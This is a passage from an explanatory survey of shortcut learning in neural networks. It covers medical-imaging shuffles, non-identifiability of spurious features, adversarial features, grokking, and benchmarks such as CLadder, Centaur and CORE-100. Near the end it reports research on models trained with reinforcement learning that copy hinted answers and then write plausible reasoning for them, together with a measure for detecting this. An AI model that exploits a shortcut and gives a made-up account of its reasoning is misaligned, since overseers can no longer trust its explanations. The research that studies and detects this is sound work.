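Retraining only the last layer may be another limitation, because a new last layer can't restore information that the earlier layers have lost. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) reports that shortcut learning in vision models is spread throughout the network and also damages core features.

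### Shuffling medical data

Hospitals often use different equipment or settings for different patients, which leaves traces that correlate with disease. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, estimated how much such traces inflate test scores without identifying the traces themselves. They shuffled the pixels within each image, which preserved the amounts of dark and light but removed the anatomy. They also shuffled the time points of heart recordings and the words and letters of hospital notes, then trained a new model on the shuffled data.

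A doctor can't diagnose anything from a shuffled X-ray. If the model scores better than chance, the information must come from something that shuffling preserves, which they assume will not carry over to other hospitals. Their estimate of the AUC at a new hospital is

(normal AUC) − (AUC on shuffled data) + 0.5

One model detected COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.99 on X-rays from its own source, and its shuffled counterpart reached 0.80. The formula gives about 0.69, and the model's AUC on X-rays from a different source was 0.64.

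The study used 13 datasets from 207,487 patients. On average, the normal AUC was 0.20 higher than the AUC on outside data, while the estimate was 0.04 too low. Some of the estimate's errors were much larger. For one set of heart recordings, the estimate was 0.52 and the outside AUC was 0.70. For models trained on CheXpert, the normal AUC of 0.79 was closer to the outside results of 0.76 and 0.77 than the estimate of 0.72 was.

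Ong Ly and colleagues also tested their main assumption by running the shuffled models on shuffled data from other hospitals. The average AUC was 0.52, so almost none of what these models had learned carried over. Training on data from two hospitals didn't solve the problem. A model trained on two X-ray collections scored 0.82 on data from those collections and 0.77 on a third. They suggest that such a model may first recognise the hospital and then apply the shortcuts that work there. That would be a nonlinear shortcut, because the meaning of one cue would depend on another.

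Shuffling detects a cue only if the cue changes the mix of pixel values. In the pictures of stars and moons, shuffling would preserve the difference in size but destroy the position, which the network used. The method can therefore miss a combination that depends on where things are. For these cases, Ong Ly and colleagues suggest other alterations, such as hiding the lungs, but these can also miss shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues found strong signs of shortcuts when they masked chest X-rays, but found no such signs in the accuracy results for glaucoma, an eye disease.

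When investigators suspect a particular source of data, they can test it more directly. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi, 2026) compares how a cancer model behaves when its training data leave out a whole group, such as all the samples from one hospital, and when they include only some of that group's classes. The investigator needs to know which hospital each sample came from, but not what distinguishes one hospital's samples from another's.

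### Comparing different kinds of network

The number of possible rules grows so fast with the number of features that nobody can check them all. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs and about 10³⁰⁸ ways to assign two labels to them. This problem is sometimes called the "curse of shortcuts". An investigator who removes every known shortcut from a dataset still can't be sure that none remains.

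Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating data bias and ensuring reliable evaluation of AI models*, propose shortcut hull learning. It describes shortcuts through the probabilities of inputs and labels, so researchers don't have to list them as words or objects. It finds them by training several models with different inductive biases, so they tend to learn different rules from the same data. Each model can reveal shortcuts that others are slow to learn.

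Zhou and colleagues used this method to build a dataset of topological problems meant to be free of shortcuts. Topology deals with properties such as whether a figure is in one piece, which often can't be judged from any small part of a picture. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which of these properties simple networks could represent. Zhou and colleagues tested which ones modern networks learn.

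Convolutional networks did better than transformers. Researchers had usually considered them weaker at such tasks because they combine small neighbouring patches step by step, whereas a transformer can connect distant parts of an image in a single layer. If the dataset has no important shortcuts that the suite missed, the result shows that being able to connect distant parts doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to do so. The result covers only one family of problems.

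There is good evidence that different networks favour different shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail (2025) found that convolutional networks with low learning rates were less likely to rely entirely on a shortcut. Vision transformers almost entirely ignored the real features when a shortcut was present, especially without information about each patch's position. Disagreement between models is therefore useful because it shows that the data allow more than one rule.

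Agreement is much harder to interpret, because the models may all have learned the core feature or may all have learned the same shortcut. BERT and RoBERTa both used six of the features that *UNMASK* found. *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?* reports that convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, both learn shortcuts based on frequency patterns, such as fine or coarse texture. The models in a suite share training data, and usually a loss function and some form of gradient descent, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

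Adding more varied models makes it less likely that they all use the same shortcut, but can't rule it out. The suite could also miss a shortcut based on the parity of many features because none of its models can learn it. That shortcut wouldn't harm those models, but a later model with different pretraining might use it.

### Two features that can swap roles

Someone who found every predictive feature in a dataset might still be unable to tell which were spurious. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that the examples and their labels don't contain enough information to settle this in general.

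Their example has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and a label y. The data come from two environments, meaning two sets of conditions such as two hospitals, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. In the combined data, x₁ matches the label 75% of the time and x₂ matches it 85% of the time. The four possible cases occur as follows:

| | x₂ matches y | x₂ doesn't match y |
|---|---|---|
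| x₁ matches y | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| x₁ doesn't match y | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Two processes could have produced this table. In the first, x₁ determines the label, with a 25% chance of error in both environments. The label then influences x₂, which matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Here x₂ is spurious because its relation to the label changes between environments.

In the other process, x₂ determines the label, with a 15% chance of error in both environments. x₁ is spurious and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

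| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁ determines y** | | | |
| x₁ matches y | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| x₂ matches y | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| **x₂ determines y** | | | |
| x₁ matches y | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| x₂ matches y | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The combined columns are identical. In both processes the two features are also independent given the label, so every cell of the earlier table is the same too. More examples would only make the estimates of those four numbers more precise. A method that receives only the combined data must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. The same reasoning applies if x₂ is itself a combination of features, such as a parity.

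Lin and colleagues showed this with coloured digits. In the usual version of the dataset, shape determines the label and colour is the shortcut. They made another version with the roles reversed. In both test sets, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A method that tries to infer the environments from the data scored 67.2% on the usual version but 17.8% on the reversed one. A method that is given the true environments and looks for a rule that works equally well in all of them scored 66.4% on the usual version and 84.7% on the reversed one.

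Every automated search therefore needs an outside assumption to decide what counts as a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues assume that shortcuts are simple, and Ong Ly and colleagues assume that the arrangement of an image is more reliable than its mix of pixel values. *UNMASK* relies on a language model's judgement of which patterns the task doesn't logically require. These assumptions may be reasonable for a particular task, but the same labelled examples can't confirm them.

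Extra information can reveal the environments if it is related to what changes between them. Lin and colleagues show that a record of when or where someone collected each example can be enough, under certain conditions. But having several environments doesn't help with a shortcut that stays the same in all of them, as the patient's sex might in the COVID-19 X-rays.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

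Even if a search finds a real shortcut, training the network not to use it may make the network do worse on examples where a different shortcut misleads it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that reducing reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on another. One of its two benchmarks is UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and another object in the scene are cues to the label.

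In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains how this can happen even in a linear model. Suppose that the core feature matches the label 80% of the time, the background 90% and the object 75%, and that the three are independent given the label. The odds that each feature is right are then 4 to 1, 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. With enough data, a logistic regression in effect multiplies the odds of the features that support the true label and divides by the odds of those that oppose it. It answers correctly if the result is above 1.

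| Examples with a reliable core feature | With both shortcuts | After removing the object cue |
|---|---|---|
| Background misleads, object helps | 4 × 3 / 9 = 1.33 (correct) | 4 / 9 = 0.44 (wrong) |
| Both mislead | 4 / (9 × 3) = 0.15 (wrong) | 4 / 9 = 0.44 (wrong) |

Removing the object cue makes the model fail on examples that it used to get right, even though its weight on the background hasn't changed. The object cue had been offsetting the misleading background in those examples. A larger background gap on a benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a network relies on the background more than before.

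Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as one removes more shortcuts. It isn't necessary to remove them all. If one removed the background cue instead, the core feature would outweigh the object by 4 to 3, and the model would be right in every group where the core feature was reliable. It is most efficient to remove the strongest shortcut first.

The simulations closely matched the theory, and deep networks showed the predicted pattern on synthetic and real images. But the exact rule assumes that every training example has been edited to make the removed cue uninformative. When only half of the examples were edited in the simulations, just 35% of the predicted failures occurred. A linear model also doesn't cover everything that networks do when several shortcuts are present. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in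 transformers, suggests that adding a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one. It also says that the effects of such interactions are still unknown.

Errors in automated editing can also undo the benefit. In one simulation with otherwise perfect data, Alavi included one faulty edit in a set of 1,000 training examples. The edit changed the core feature but kept the old label. Once the model fitted that example, its accuracy on the worst group was zero. A penalty on large weights made the model less fragile.

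Finally, a search that changes one cue at a time can miss two shortcuts that change the answer only when both are reversed. Suppose a linear model is trained on data where every feature always agrees with the label, and the core feature contributes 3 to the score while two shortcuts contribute 2 each. Reversing either shortcut leaves a score of 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the answer stays the same. Reversing both gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which changes the answer. Alavi observed the same problem in deep networks trained to tell cats from dogs with four planted shortcuts. Measuring how much each edit changes the score, rather than whether it changes the answer, would reveal both shortcuts in the linear example.

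## Do hidden shortcuts show that networks match patterns rather than generalise?

No search can rule out every shortcut, so a sceptic can always suggest that a network's good score comes from one that nobody has found. This is a good reason not to treat the score as proof that the network learned the task, but it doesn't show that the network failed to learn it. To find out, researchers have to test the network under new conditions or examine how it computes its answers. The results differ between networks and tasks.

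### The sceptical argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Training favours any rule that lowers the loss, whether or not it is the intended one.
2. Shortcuts lower the loss.
3. Investigators can rule out only the simpler shortcuts, because there are too many combinations of features to check.
4. A high score on data like the training data may therefore come from an undiscovered shortcut.
5. So a high score doesn't show that the network learned the task.

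A hidden shortcut doesn't prove that a network only matches patterns, though people sometimes conclude this. The intended rule also lowers the loss, so the first two steps apply to it as much as to any shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues offer a more careful version, based on the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice in 1903 not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Rats, for example, once learned to find their way through a maze by the smell of its paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly. They lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. "Morgan's canon for machine learning" is not to credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its results.

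The canon is a sensible default because networks that score well on language benchmarks have often turned out to use cue words or lexical overlap. It also avoids the faulty last step, since it is about what researchers should claim rather than what networks can do. Geirhos and colleagues themselves accept that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

If a sceptic names a cue, researchers can measure how much of a network's score it accounts for. If the sceptic proposes only some unknown combination of features, no score on ordinary test data could count against the proposal. It becomes testable once the sceptic specifies conditions under which the shortcut should fail.

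Even a small test of this kind can be very informative. If a shortcut is no better than guessing on 20 new yes-or-no questions, a network that relied on it would get 19 or more right only about once in 50,000 attempts. A perfect score on a million ordinary examples, where the shortcut always works, would provide no evidence that the network wasn't relying on it.

A person's answers also leave open which rule they are following. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added larger numbers, their past answers don't show whether they were following addition or quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) applies this kind of problem to testing language models. No finite set of answers can rule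 out every alternative rule, so a standard that required this would also imply that nobody has learned to add.

Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warns of two mistakes opposite to the one Morgan warned against. One is overlooking that something unrelated to an ability, such as an awkward test format, can stop a model from showing it. The other is dismissing a model's method as incompetent because people would do the task differently.

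Any network that gets new examples right has generalised from some pattern, so the contrast between matching patterns and generalising is also misleading. The question is which new examples the pattern covers. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that confidently label certain abstract patterns as guitars. These networks have extended what they learned to very unfamiliar images, but in a way nobody intended.

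### Real patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that such an alteration can exploit patterns that predict the real categories, rather than a quirk of the network unrelated to them.

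They altered ordinary photographs slightly until a trained network assigned each one to another class, then gave each photograph that class as its new label. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained new networks on these relabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
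|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where every dog might be relabelled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs cats, and would get almost every ordinary picture wrong. The trained network got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, when guessing would give 10%. The faint alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class. When the new class was random, a little visible information may also have leaked into the altered pictures, but here visible information would have led the network to the wrong answer.

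Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function of the picture, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of

y × f(x)

is clearly above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an opponent alters every picture, within set limits, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. The patterns in the experiment are useful but not robust. This definition covers combinations of pixels as well as single ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patterns depend on interactions.

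Different networks also seem to share these patterns, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on altered pictures, and the types that scored higher on ordinary photographs were also easier to fool with examples made for the original network. This is another reason agreement between networks is weak evidence that they learned the intended rule.

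What these networks learned worked on new photographs, so they had not simply memorised their training data. But they did not recognise dogs and cats as people do, and a tiny change to the picture could reverse their answers. A rule can therefore generalise to new samples without being the intended one.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that research groups who had doubted the finding later replicated and extended it. It asks whether the patterns are real properties of the objects or artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a feature is truly useful only if it is useful across different training methods.

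Another possible cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and found that training a standard image network on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two explanations. In a toy dataset with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, a network trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 faint ones, so it had fewer to store. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, and the network only had to reproduce its input, not classify it. The result shows that the explanations can fit together, but not that they do in image classifiers.

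### How a preference for simple rules can help

Simplicity bias leads networks to shortcuts, but a network with no preference among rules couldn't generalise at all. Seven yes-or-no features can form 128 different inputs, and 2¹²⁸ different rules can assign one of two labels to each input. If a network has seen the labels of 100 inputs, 2²⁸ rules, or about 268 million, still fit them. For any unseen input, exactly half of these rules give each label, so choosing among them at random would be no better than guessing.

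*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports an experiment on rules of this size, which recorded the rule that an untrained network computed with each of 100 million random sets of weights. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is an estimate of its complexity in bits.

The strength of this preference matters because the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Each rule also becomes about half as likely, so the two effects roughly cancel. With a weaker preference, complex rules would dominate because there are so many more of them. The same study found this in networks with much larger random weights, which generalised less well when the correct rule was simple.

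Simplicity bias therefore favours the intended rule when that rule is simpler than the shortcuts that fit the data. The benefit shrank as the target rule became more complex. In a task such as language inference, where a correct rule would be very complex but a rule based on a cue word is simple, the bias can favour the shortcut. The random-weight measurements come from networks with only seven inputs, so they are weak evidence of how strong the preference is in large trained networks.

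### An algorithm inside a small network

Modular addition, or addition on a clock face, is a simple example of a rule that depends entirely on an interaction between its inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. If every pair of numbers is equally common, neither number alone predicts the answer, because each number leads to every answer equally often. With only two numbers, 0 and 1, modular addition is XOR.

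The code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI follow the same rule with three numbers. Let A, E and C in the premise stand for 0, 1 and 2, and likewise B, D and F in the hypothesis. If entailment, neutral and contradiction are also numbered 0, 1 and 2, the label is always the sum of the two code words modulo 3. This rule is a shortcut in that dataset, but it is the intended rule in an arithmetic task.

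In 2023 Nanda and colleagues examined networks trained on modular addition and worked out how they did it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the result as an algorithm based on trigonometric identities. In outline, the network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle θa, like the position of a clock hand. It then combines two numbers with identities such as

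cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa) cos(θb) − sin(θa) sin(θb)

and gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(θ(a + b − c))

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. The network computes this score for several values of θ and adds the results. A wrong answer may score almost as well as the right one for one value of θ, but is unlikely to do so for all of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds a similar process in two-layer networks and describes it as a majority vote.

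This method also works for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. The networks got nearly all the training examples right early on, but their accuracy on new pairs stayed near chance for a long time before rising sharply, a pattern called grokking. Measurements inside the network showed that the general algorithm developed gradually throughout the plateau. Once it was complete, the network lost the components that had memorised answers.

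The survey also describes a theory by Varma and colleagues in which the two solutions compete. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, favours the solution that needs smaller weights. With enough training data this is the general algorithm, because memorising more examples requires larger weights while the general algorithm's weights can stay the same size. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general algorithm goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

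The example shows that training a network to lower a loss can produce a general method, not only shortcuts or memorised answers. But it comes from small networks and a task with a limited set of inputs, and the algorithm the networks learned uses mathematics that researchers could recognise. It would be much harder to tell whether an unfamiliar calculation in a larger network was a general method.

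### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models seem to do arithmetic with what Nikankin and colleagues (2024) call a "bag of heuristics", rather than with a general algorithm or a memorised table. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Nikankin's team identified the neurons that mattered for arithmetic and described the pattern each one responded to.

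A model can combine partial rules to produce an exact answer. Suppose it is adding 47 and 36. One group of neurons might favour answers between 80 and 89, and another might favour answers ending in 3. Only 83 satisfies both. The same neurons would also help with many sums that were not in the training data, so the model generalises, but it can fail on sums where too few of its partial rules apply.

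*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* reports a related finding in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, after training on arithmetic. A linear classifier could read the last digit of each of the two numbers being added from the model's internal state, but could hardly read the last digit of their sum. The sum's last digit depends only on the other two, so the internal state contained the information needed to compute it. The model may have encoded the result in a nonlinear form that the classifier couldn't detect. The paper concludes that training on a limited range of numbers can produce an orderly internal representation without producing a procedure for adding numbers beyond that range.

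The 2026 study tested how language models compare amounts with units, such as 2 kilometres and 1,500 metres. It measured how well candidate rules predicted the models' answers and matched the effects of changing the models' internal activity. The evidence favoured separate rules of thumb for numbers and units, but the researchers acknowledge that their methods can't rule out exact calculation and that one model may contain both.

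### Computer-checked proofs

Computer-checked proofs are strong evidence against the general conclusion that networks match patterns rather than generalise. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced such proofs for three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Only five contestants fully solved the hardest of the three.

Cues in a test set can't explain such a result. A cue helps a classifier choose between a few labels, but a proof checker accepts an argument only if every step is valid. The organisers also set new problems each year, so the system could not simply repeat a published proof.

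The proofs do not show how the system found them, and they provide little evidence about tasks without a reliable checker. A proof checker can reject a thousand failed attempts and accept the one that works, but a doctor reading an X-ray has no such checker. A system can therefore find difficult proofs and still rely on shortcuts in other tasks.

### A causal-reasoning test with an XOR cue

CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Because it can always produce new questions, models can't simply memorise the answers. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that models can instead learn patterns in how the program generates questions.

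Many of its questions describe a network of causes, give the chance of some outcome without and with a treatment, and ask whether the treatment would increase or decrease that chance. One can get nearly all of these right from two features:

| | Asks about an increase | Asks about a decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Chance is higher with treatment | yes | no |
| Chance is lower with treatment | no | yes |

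This is XOR. Pacchiardi and colleagues had earlier used a linear classifier and found CLadder to be among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues used a random forest, which can detect interactions, and it averaged 87% across all question types. They also used different features, so the change of classifier may explain only part of the difference in results.

They then tested whether language models used the information needed for causal reasoning. Removing the background conditions and the network of causes lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because comparing the two chances is the correct method if nothing else influences both the treatment and the outcome. That may be a reasonable assumption when the question doesn't include any other influence.

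Other changes are harder to defend. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

Clarke and colleagues also tried leading models on CounterBench, a separate test with similar wording. Every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that the models had probably seen CLadder data in training and learned its patterns. Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish their training data.

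The random forest makes the CounterBench result difficult to interpret. It was trained only on CLadder but scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the language models, which failed there, were evidently not using the same combination of cues. Their failure is good evidence that their CLadder scores don't measure a general ability to reason about causes, but it doesn't show what they had learned instead.

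### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur outperformed models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

Xie and Zhu replied in 2025 with *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's sequences of choices. For example, someone who has pressed the same button five times may be likely to press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the researchers removed the task description, but did worse on other tasks when they removed the past choices.

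Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it best matched people. It beat the specialised models on all four without the instructions, and again when the instructions told it always to answer "J". A model that followed those instructions would have predicted people's choices very badly. Given only the past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. It predicted choices best with the original prompts, so it was using some of the information besides past choices.

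Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and separated the parts of the prompt more carefully. They measured how much of a model's predictive ability survived each change by

R = (ln k − loss with the altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with the original prompt)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from giving them equal probability. R is 1 if nothing is lost, 0 if the predictions are no better than chance, and negative if they are worse. These are the averages for eight models on 27 experiments:

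| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| With generic words in place of what people saw and the results of their choices | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found. But the models needed information about what people had seen and how their choices had turned out. Past choices alone were not enough on average, though they were enough for some tasks.

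A model that has only lost useful information could still give every option equal probability, so a negative R means it was confidently wrong. This suggests the altered prompts were unfamiliar enough to confuse the models, which would exaggerate how much they relied on the missing details. The researchers also didn't repeat the test on Centaur itself.

A separate test supports their view that the models adapted to the task. Shuffling earlier trials changed the predictions in an experiment where each offer depended on the person's last answer, but hardly changed them in one where the trials were independent.

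The limits were clearer on new experiments. All 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained outperformed the best language model that lacked this training on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a similar weakness in Centaur, which did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting task outside its training data.

The dispute is partly about what the model is for. People's habits of repeating or alternating choices are legitimate evidence if the aim is to predict what they will choose, but a model that relies on those habits is using a shortcut if it is meant to explain how people solve a task.

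### Tests that separate the explanations

A test can distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut only if the two lead to different results. Three kinds of change can produce such a difference:

| Change to the input | Using the intended rule | Using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Change a relevant fact but keep the cue | the answer changes | the answer stays the same |
| Change the cue but keep the relevant facts | the answer stays the same | the answer changes |
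| Remove information the task needs | accuracy falls to chance | accuracy stays high |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used the first kind of change. They began by asking whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a question many language models get wrong. You have to drive, because the car must be there to be washed. But a model that answers "drive" may only be defaulting to the cautious option. If you are going there to buy a gift card, you can walk, and such a model will still answer "drive".

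Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of questions like these, with and without a hidden requirement. They score a model by

selectivity = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often it chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that option when it doesn't. A model that always says "drive" has a p_A of 1 and a p_R of 1, so its selectivity is 0.

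| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Nine of the ten models tested were less selective than people, although the human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which people agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered every question of the usual kind, where the requirement applies, but ranked fourth in selectivity. Its selectivity of 0.816 means that the requirement usually changed its answer, but the model sometimes applied the requirement where it should not have.

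A further experiment with seven open models suggests why. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured each model's preference for walking. The preference fell with distance along a similarly shaped curve whether or not the car had to be there, and the need for the car only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. The correct rule is an interaction, because distance should stop mattering once the car is needed. The models instead behaved as if they added the two considerations, so the shortcut in this case is close to linear, unlike the intended rule.

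A network can reach a correct answer through a calculation that partly depends on irrelevant details. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) changed only such details in the problems they gave to language models. One physics problem was to find an object's kinetic energy, and its text also included the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas they tried, but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times as high for the smallest floor as for the largest. A computer algebra program confirmed that the added details could not affect the correct answers. With a 1.65-fold drop in probability as the threshold, irrelevant details affected Qwen on 50.0% of 140 sets of problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 22.9%.

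Removing a suspected cue also helps test written reasoning, since a model can use a shortcut and then write a plausible argument for the answer. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics problems where each problem's question number was its answer. They counted a response as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with the question number but wrong without it. This definition misses cases where a model could have solved the problem but copied the answer anyway.

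Models tended to become confident in their final answer early in their written reasoning when they used the hint, and more gradually when they worked out the answer. A measure of this early confidence distinguished the two types of response with an AUC of 0.874 for mathematics and 0.774 in a similar experiment with code. The measure could help find suspicious answers when nobody knows which hint to remove, but it would also flag an easy problem that the model solved at once.

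When nobody suspects a particular shortcut, researchers can generate examples of the same task in a different way, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did with the SimpleLogic puzzles. A general procedure should work on both sets, while a shortcut tied to one generator will probably fail on the other. Failure may also come from unfamiliar wording or a harder test, so a useful control is to train the same network on some of the new examples, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. If the network then succeeds, it was capable of the task, and the original training had taught it a different rule.
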